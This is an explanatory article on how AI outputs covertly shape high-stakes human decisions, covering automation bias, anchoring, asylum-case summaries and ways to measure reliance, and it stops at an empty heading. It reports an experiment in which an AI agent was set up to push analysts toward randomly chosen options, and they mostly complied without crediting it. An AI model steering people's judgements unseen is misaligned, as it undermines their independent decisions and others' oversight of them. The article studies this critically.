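# Hidden influence of AI outputs on high-stakes human decisions

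## What is hidden influence on a decision?

Doctors, recruiters, lenders and public officials now make some decisions with an AI system's output in front of them, such as a summary of the file, a score for the applicant or a proposed diagnosis. The output has a hidden influence when it has a causal effect on the decision and the decision-maker does not perceive or does not report that effect.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview for the official who decides the claim. Suppose that an applicant gives two different dates for an arrest, then explains that they come from two different calendars. The summary includes both dates but omits the explanation. The caseworker reads the summary, refuses the claim and, when a colleague asks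 why, says that the account was inconsistent. The caseworker is sincere, but that reason came from the summary, and the caseworker could find this out only by going back to the transcript.

The case is invented but plausible. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the tool follows the "human in the loop" principle, meaning that officials can use it as an aid but not to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). The imagined caseworker meets the literal terms of that principle. According to an earlier answer, also on Parallel Parliament, specialists in the pilot checked every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that remained.

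An AI recommendation here means any AI output that favours one decision, whether a score, a ranking, a diagnosis, a draft or an argument. The summary in the example counts, although nobody designed it to recommend anything. Philosophers have used "hidden influence" more narrowly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) equates it with manipulation, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", which suggests that somebody is doing the subverting. In the example, nobody set out to mislead the caseworker, but the applicant still lost the claim. The wider sense used here therefore requires only a causal effect, not intent.

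### Automation bias

Much of what researchers know about such effects comes from work on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough against other available evidence. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong automated recommendation, as the caseworker did, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A caseworker would make an error of omission if they never learned of a death threat because the summary left it out.

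The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happened as cockpit computers took over navigation and fault diagnosis. For *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which both errors were possible. They traced the errors to pilots' use of automated cues as a substitute for looking and thinking. They also found that, much as in the asylum example, pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

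Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of work, describes a student experiment that shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on six others. The average numbers of correct responses were as follows (the figures for these twelve trap events follow from Skitka's error counts and totals by subtraction).

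| Type of event | Number of events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompts correctly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stays silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid prompts wrongly | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while people without the aid almost never missed those events. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but her own averages imply about 59%.) The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a reliable gauge was on the same screen. They guessed that the aid notified them correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they were not following it out of exaggerated faith.

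In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or neglecting it, which they blamed mostly on false alarms. *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), treated both patterns as established. The corresponding terms for AI advice are overreliance, accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance, rejecting right ones. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, a drop in attention when several tasks compete for it, occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

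Researchers have since applied the concept to AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identifies automation bias as a cause of harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI estimates improved their performance overall, but also led them to replace initially correct assessments with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%.

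The comparison with cockpits is imperfect, however. Skitka's students could check the aid against a gauge at a glance. A language model (the kind of AI system that produces text) gives its reader prose, often with reasons attached, and that prose may replace the source the reader would need to check it against. According to a legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN, the asylum tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas an index would only have organised the existing material. This probably makes errors of omission harder to catch, since nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing.

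### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of existing research, is the broadest recent assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel includes nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report classes automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and concludes that it persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Another study cited in the report found that a chatbot used as a writing aid shifted both the opinions in people's texts and the writers' own opinions toward those it suggested.

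Bengio and colleagues conclude that people show automation bias "in some contexts", and that its size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result. They give no general estimate of how often it changes a decision. They say that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, but that independent researchers have little access to data on real use, long-term studies are scarce, and claims about the combined effect on institutions remain highly speculative. Annotating data is also very different from deciding whether to refuse asylum. This evidence appears to establish that automation bias occurs with AI tools, but estimating its size in any particular profession requires evidence from that profession.

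### Anchoring, nudges and leans

Automation bias implies that somebody accepted an output too readily, but influence can also be partial. Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer seen first on a later judgement. A pathologist who estimates 30% tumour cells and then sees an AI estimate of 50% may settle on 40% without accepting the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The AI estimate weighed nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own earlier one, and its weight increased under time pressure.

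A nudge alters people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them. Listing one candidate at the top of a ranking is a nudge, and so is placing an AI summary above the source documents.

A lean is the direction in which an AI system pushes between two defensible options. Neither option is wrong, so no accuracy check will find the lean. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic created one artificially. They had an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work for a user) argue for a randomly chosen side of each of four methodological choices, without misrepresenting the data. The analysts who worked with it chose that side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

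### Three ways in which influence stays hidden

A decision-maker may not know that an AI output is slanted. The caseworker knows about the summary and may freely admit to relying on it, but does not know that another summary of the same interview, equally short and fluent, would have pointed toward granting the claim. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) starts from the observation that a language model can alter, omit or add information when it summarises, and so change how the reader sees the matter. Agents can introduce a slant earlier, during the analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers represented. The agents sometimes behaved like a Bayesian analyst, weighing new data against prior beliefs, and in particular settings like a motivated one, using evidence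 selectively to support a favoured conclusion. Users have trouble anticipating an agent's prior beliefs, and even those who expect it to have a view may expect the wrong one.

Slants of this kind can affect readers' attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants viewed mock search pages on publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than actual decisions, but because participants were randomly assigned, the study is strong evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

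People can also know all about an output and still not realise that it changed their judgement. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran a randomised experiment with 278 people who read AI summaries and user reviews of products. Both changed what people thought of the products. Participants said they preferred the user reviews, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Sometimes people do notice the influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), AI advice tailored to the participant's context led people to revise their rankings more often and move them closer to the AI's ranking, and these participants reported feeling more influenced. Their opinion of the AI did not detectably change, so an organisation that only asked its staff whether they liked the tool would have missed its effect on their choices.

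Finally, the decision-maker may know that the output mattered while the record does not show it. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) states that applicants are not told that officials use AI in their case, and that they cannot see or correct the summaries of their interviews. Open Rights Group campaigns against the tools, so its wider conclusions call for some caution, but this is a factual claim about procedure. If it is right, an applicant cannot trace a refusal to the summary, even when the caseworker knows that the summary contributed to it.

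An outside observer may be unable to tell whether someone failed to notice an influence or noticed it and didn't report it. In the Anthropic experiment, Mediafax reports, 77% of the analysts later justified their choices with arguments the agent had supplied, and only 15% mentioned where these came from. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary on the trial, points out that it is unclear whether they did this knowingly. The difference matters because a rule that staff must declare their use of AI can help when they know about an influence and leave it out, but does little when they sincerely believe that the argument was their own.

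### When influence is a fault

Influence is not bad in itself, since accurate advice should change decisions. In Skitka's table, users with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the events where it was right, and about six fewer on the twelve events where it was silent or wrong. If they had ignored the aid, they would have avoided all the errors it induced but still given about five fewer correct responses in a hundred. A safeguard that merely makes people follow AI recommendations less often could easily have the same result.

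TecnoAndroid raises a related objection to alarm over the Anthropic trial, arguing that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. That seems right about any single analyst, since people often adopt good arguments from colleagues and rarely credit them. But a coin toss decided which good argument each analyst heard, and the analysts' choices followed the toss. If thousands of decision-makers consult the same system and it leans one way, each may reason well while their decisions all shift in a direction that nobody chose.

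Three questions help to separate earned influence from the rest.

- Was the advice right? Where it leaned between two defensible options this question has no answer, and the other two must carry the weight.
- Did the person weigh it? To weigh advice is to compare it with the other evidence at hand, in such a way that contrary evidence could have changed the outcome. A doctor who approves a correct diagnosis without opening the scan has been lucky.
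- Can anyone else see its effect? A colleague, an auditor, a court or the person affected should be able to establish what the AI output was and what it contributed.

The imagined caseworker fails on all three counts: the summary was misleading, the caseworker did not open the transcript, and the stated reason did not indicate its source. Most real cases will be more mixed. An official might check a sound summary against the transcript, agree with it and never mention it. The applicant would not have received a wrong decision, but nobody reviewing the file could tell whether the official had checked the summary.

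## Why do people follow a wrong or slanted recommendation?

Checking a summary against its transcript takes time, and most checks reveal no errors. People may therefore decide that checking isn't worth the effort, and sometimes they are right. But people also follow bad advice when checking it would take almost no effort, so an explanation also has to cover attention, trust, first impressions, wording and layout. Few experiments separate these mechanisms cleanly.

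### The cost of checking

As an invented example, suppose an AI tool gives a wrong recommendation in 5% of cases, each uncaught error causes a loss of 100, and a check costs 6 and always reveals any error. The expected gain from checking a case is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the cost of the check, so a person who wants to minimise total cost does not check. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 6%, the cost of a check divided by the loss.

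| Tool's error rate | Expected gain from a check | Does the person check? | Uncaught errors per 100 cases | Total cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Yes | 0 | 600 |
| 5% | 5 | No | 5 | 500 |
| 1% | 1 | No | 1 | 100 |

More accurate tools therefore receive less scrutiny. When a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the person stops checking, so uncaught errors rise from none to five in a hundred. The combined burden of checking and errors still falls, so it would be odd to call this person biased.

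People have less reason to check a recommendation when they do not bear the loss from an error. If checking takes effort equivalent to 6, a caseworker who feels only a tenth of the harm from a wrong refusal (10 instead of 100) gains from checking only if the tool is wrong in more than 60% of cases. Some cases can also be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking all of them. If the tool is wrong in 20% of interviews that involve two calendars, checking one of those interviews prevents an expected loss of 20 for someone who bears the full harm, which exceeds the effort of 6. It then makes sense to check selectively, but that requires knowing where the tool tends to fail.

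The effort of checking does not fully explain why people follow wrong recommendations. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, students could check the aid with a glance at the gauges, and they believed it was wrong often enough that they should have checked nearly every instruction. Yet they followed most of the wrong ones, so it seems unlikely that they had decided checking wasn't worth the effort.

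### Attention and trust

Inattention is probably part of the reason people follow a wrong or slanted recommendation. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey linked both automation bias and complacency to a lack of monitoring, with attention playing the central role. People tend to avoid mental effort, and accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. On this view, people can skip a check without deciding to, because their attention has already moved to something else. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists repetitive tasks, pressure, complexity and fatigue as conditions that make this worse.

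People tend to monitor an automated system less closely when it has a good track record. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. But even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer errors than people doing the task by hand, so having the aid seems to reduce vigilance by itself. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail only once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error.

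*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. However, the two kinds of automation differed in both average accuracy and predictability, and a tool that is sometimes visibly bad may keep people alert because it is unpredictable.

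People can come to trust an AI within a single session. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to sort images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. In their first experiment, with 169 psychology students, a fictitious AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but always mislabelled the ten samples with a particular 40/60 split. They kept these ten samples out of the first ten trials so that the AI would seem reliable at the start. Students who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students working alone.

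In the second experiment, run online with 199 people, those with the AI made more of these errors in later trials than in earlier ones. Vicente and Matute suggest that people monitored the samples less as they got used to the tool, but acknowledge that fatigue could have had the same effect. In both experiments, people who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate. They gave these ratings afterwards, so their trust may have been either a cause or a result of missing the AI's errors. In a third experiment, there was no such correlation, and about 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. Many of them still relied on it, so knowing that a tool sometimes fails evidently does not ensure that a person notices a particular failure.

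### Anchoring and difficult tasks

Anchoring can affect even people who do examine the evidence. Researchers often measure its strength by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. The pathologist imagined earlier moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way.

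In an experiment with pathologists, a statistical model was fitted to their final estimates. The AI's number had a weight of 0.44 in the model, and the pathologist's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The pathologists assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI's weight was 0.48 for those images and 0.41 for the rest. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells required for a DNA test. The pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. But the errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4.

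These weights may overstate the AI's influence. Every pathologist had the AI in the second round, so the study did not measure how much the estimates would have changed on a second look alone. If the AI's estimate and a fresh look both tend toward the truth, the new estimate will resemble the AI's even if the pathologist ignored it. A rushed first estimate is also noisier, which could account for some of the apparent effect of time pressure. But Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists still moved toward the AI's estimates, though less, when those estimates were poor, which is harder to explain without the AI's influence.

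People also rely on advice more when a task is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments with about 1,500 people, who estimated the number of people in a photograph, saw advice and then estimated again. The advice was identical except for its label, which was either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other people". In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by about 11 percentage points on easy photographs. The label's effect was 3.6 points larger on difficult photographs, and this increase was almost the same in the other two experiments.

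That extra increase is small, and Bogert and colleagues note that other researchers have found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect. Difficulty itself had a larger effect, raising the weight people gave to advice by about 13 points in the first experiment even when the advice came from the crowd. Relying more on advice when a task is harder is reasonable as long as the advice is good, but it means that people rely on advice most when they are least able to tell whether it is wrong.

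### Fluent answers and "I don't know"

Language models usually give a fluent answer whether or not they have good grounds for it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how this affects people who can decline to answer. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

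| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, advice on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, advice on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3, advice on request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3, advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice always shown | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% |

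With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI 9.2%. Average confidence, which only the second experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

Having money at stake helped a little. In the third experiment, participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the roughly 27% that people achieved without AI. People seem to take the consequences of an error into account, as assumed in the earlier illustration, but here the effect was far too small to undo the harm.

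Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, since the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so anyone who thought an AI would probably be right about films had a reason to answer. How far the effect would persist with a tool that is usually right remains untested, as the researchers say.

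The experiments also do not isolate the effect of fluency, because no group saw the same wrong answers in hesitant wording. Marcoccia and colleagues list two alternative explanations: people trust the AI, or they feel they have less to lose by committing to an answer. The work had not yet gone through peer review when Capraro discussed it with IBM Think, where he said the behaviour looked less like taking a second opinion than "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The data fit that description but do not show why people do it.

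### Defaults, badges and order

Layout determines which advice people see and when. In the fourth of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared by default instead of on request. This had little effect on how often people declined to answer, probably because most people in the earlier experiments had asked for the advice anyway. Accuracy was 7% with no money at stake, down from 11% in the third experiment, but the comparison is only suggestive because these were separate experiments.

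*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) tested whether open or covert steering works better. Participants took a sham personality test, which made the algorithm appear to know them, and later rated photographs of eight fictitious political candidates or potential dates. In the explicit version, four of the candidates had a badge reading "+90% compatibility". In the covert version, participants saw no badges but had already seen four of the faces several times, which tends to make people like a face more.

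The badge raised people's willingness to vote for a candidate by about half a standard deviation in both experiments that tested it, while familiarity had no statistically significant effect on votes. For dating, only familiarity had a significant effect. The evidence that the two methods work differently for votes and dates is weaker than these results suggest. In the first dating experiment, both methods had an estimated effect of 0.24 of a standard deviation, but only one was statistically significant. The contrast rests mainly on a final experiment with 400 people, which compared both methods in both settings. These participants also judged strangers from a photograph, with no information about party or programme, so the effects on real votes could be much smaller.

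Epstein and Robertson found that the order of search results shifted preferences between political candidates, in an experiment cited by Agudo and Matute. Highlighting can have a similar effect. Vicente and Matute suspect that their AI's coloured labels drew attention away from the tissue samples, which took more effort to read. What a tool leaves out can also affect decisions, as the errors of omission in Skitka's experiment showed.

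### Persistence and feedback loops

A biased AI can keep influencing people's decisions after they stop using it. After the AI-assisted part of Vicente and Matute's second experiment, all participants sorted another 25 samples without help. People who had used the AI misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, down from 35% while they were using it but still above the 5% for people who had never used it. The effect also extended to five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for the others.

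The third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of them. People who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples with it and 33% afterwards without it. People who started alone misclassified 7%, then 37% with the AI, so practising unaided first gave them no visible protection. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting errors. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule for sorting the samples from the AI. Everything took place within one session, so the experiments do not show whether such a bias would last through a week of unaided work.

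There is some evidence of the same thing in clinical practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers believe that the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria, which would simply be learning if those criteria were sound.

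Bias can also pass from people to AI and back. Medical AI is usually trained on records of past human decisions, so a systematic misdiagnosis in those records can become a bias in the model. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. This happened in a range of tasks and with several kinds of algorithm, including a widely used text-to-image system.

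AI might amplify a bias partly because its judgements tend to be less noisy than people's. Suppose doctors slightly underdiagnose an illness in one group of patients, but unevenly, so that many doctors get it right. A model trained on their records could apply the same slight tendency in nearly every borderline case. Doctors who use the model would then see a much more regular pattern than they saw in their colleagues' decisions, and if their new decisions were used to train the next model, the bias could grow again. Whether this happens in a given hospital depends on how it retrains its models, which laboratory tasks cannot show.

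### Algorithm aversion

People also reject good advice from machines. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, leads them to prefer their own judgement or another person's even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Bogert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human judgement. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a case from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

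Aversion to algorithms may be strongest after people see one make a mistake. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, half of the advice was bad, giving twice the true number. People gave bad advice about 11 percentage points less weight than good advice when they thought it came from a crowd, and more than 14 points less when they thought it came from an algorithm. They still gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the crowd's overall.

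Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists shows how the two tendencies can coexist. In 560 assessments with the AI, the pathologists switched to its side of the 25% threshold only 67 times, correcting an error of their own in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right. This reluctance is compatible with a substantial anchoring effect. A pathologist who first estimates 10%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and moves 44% of the way towards it ends up at about 23%, which is more than double the first estimate but still below the threshold, so the decision doesn't change.

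### Who is more susceptible?

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features. They gave a first answer, then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

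Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals suggest they counted every easy round with AI advice. The 702 people had five easy rounds each, and about 45% of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the reported total of 1,592. The cadets' total also matches the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice. The 45% rejection rate therefore probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, which casts doubt on the conclusion.

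The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem. Only someone whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably had more chances to do so because they scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, while the public in this sample made almost no such distinction.

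Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and had chosen a career in which they expect to use such systems. Experience on the job also seems to help. Pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI, although only two of the 28 had under five years' experience. General knowledge of AI is a less promising explanation, because in Kahn and colleagues' statistical model neither a person's background in AI nor their trust in it predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

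## How is an influence measured that people do not report?

An AI output has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe both decisions, because an official who has read a summary cannot decide the same case again without having read it. Researchers therefore estimate the decision they cannot observe from other people's decisions, the same person's earlier answer or other cases. These estimates do not rely on decision-makers' own accounts of the influence, so researchers can compare the two.

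### Planted errors

In the simplest design, experimenters plant errors in the AI recommendations that one group sees, while a control group does the same task without AI. They assign people to the groups at random, so the difference in error rates estimates how many errors the AI caused. The control group is needed because people also make mistakes unaided. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students working alone made nearly a third as many errors as those with the fictitious AI, so about that share of the AI group's errors would probably have happened anyway.

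This design yields two error rates:

- commission rate = wrong recommendations followed / wrong recommendations shown
- omission rate = unflagged problems missed / all unflagged problems

In Skitka's flight simulator, the commission rate was 65% and the omission rate 41%.

Some studies use other denominators, which makes their rates hard to compare. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, report that pathologists abandoned a correct judgement in 7% of all assessments made with the AI. In many of those assessments this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start, so the rate among cases where it was possible must be higher. Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% lies within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields, but a rate with this denominator also depends on how often each tool is wrong.

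A comparison between groups measures only the average effect. If a wrong recommendation misleads some people and prompts others to look harder, the two effects partly cancel. The comparison also cannot show which individuals the AI misled.

### Judgement before and after advice

To see whether a person's answer changes, researchers ask for an answer, show the person the advice and ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence.

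For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. When the two are close, small changes can produce large values. For example, someone who goes from 68 to 75 after advice of 70 gets a weight of 3.5. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Many researchers cut values off at 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can distort the average.

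Rosbach and colleagues also used a version that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The drawback is that it ignores direction. Suppose the first estimate is 30 and the advice is 70. A person who moves away from the advice to 10 scores 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25, as though they had moved a quarter of the way towards it. Final answers of 60 and 90 both score 0.75, although 60 stops short of the advice and 90 overshoots it.

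Nor does the weight show whether the influence was earned. When two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = variance of the person's errors / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the advice's errors)

If the person and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the advice is typically off by half as much as the person, its error variance is a quarter as large, and the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A pathologist who gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.5 would then be using it too little.

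For yes/no decisions, researchers measure influence by counting how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes the switch fraction from the agreement fraction. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's answer.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Person switches to the AI's answer |
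|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 70 | – |
| Person wrong, AI right | 20 | 8 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10 | 4 |

The agreement fraction is 82%, but in 70 of those 82 cases the person had already reached the same answer. The switch fraction is 40% (12 out of 30). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. However, an AI that confirms a mistaken first answer may stop someone from looking again, and excluding these cases leaves that influence unmeasured.

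A switch can be a correction or a new error. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

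In the invented example, these are 8 / 20 = 40% and 6 / 10 = 60%. The person switched in 40% of cases whether the advice was right or wrong, so they showed no ability to tell the difference, even though the second figure may look respectable. Whenever the two measures add up to 100%, the person is following right and wrong advice at the same rate.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it means that people switched in 28.1% of cases when the advice was wrong, almost as often as when it was right (29.6%). With a standard error of about three points on each figure,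 that difference could easily be chance. These participants seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, which happened to protect them when the AI was wrong.

Reporting responses to correct and wrong advice separately also prevents a misleading total. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of cases) than without them (40.0%). Readers who saw only the total might conclude that explanations helped people catch errors.

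In before-and-after designs, including the pathology experiment, people may change their answer merely because they get a second look. A group that answers twice without advice would show how often this happens. According to Mediafax, analysts in the Anthropic trial dropped their previously stated preference in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it and in 6% when it agreed. The 6% is a useful but not neutral comparison, because hearing agreement probably makes people less likely to reconsider.

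### A random lean

When two options are both defensible, experimenters can toss a coin to decide which one the AI will argue for, as Anthropic's researchers did. The toss is unrelated to the merits of the case or the person's prior views, so any systematic tendency to choose the option the AI argued for must come from the AI. Experimenters cannot plant an error and count corrections in such cases, because neither option is an error.

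The agreement rate understates the size of this effect. Call the options A and B. Let a be the share of people who choose A when the AI argues for A, and b the share who choose A when it argues for B. The effect of reversing the lean is a − b. Since each lean occurs half the time,

agreement = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

so a − b = 2 × agreement − 1. Agreement of 86%, the average in the Anthropic trial, therefore means that reversing the lean changed the share choosing an option by 72 percentage points. The result does not require the options to be equally popular. If 96% choose A when the AI favours it and 24% choose A when it favours B, agreement is still 86%.

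This design compares one lean with the opposite lean. To measure how far either moves people from their unaided choice, researchers also need a randomly chosen group without the AI. The 11 analysts in the Anthropic trial who worked without an agent are not such a group, because they chose to work that way and had less experience on average. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider, reports that the researchers also strengthened the leans on purpose. The trial can therefore show how strongly an agent can influence people, but agents in everyday use may influence them less or have no consistent lean.

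### Testing whether people noticed

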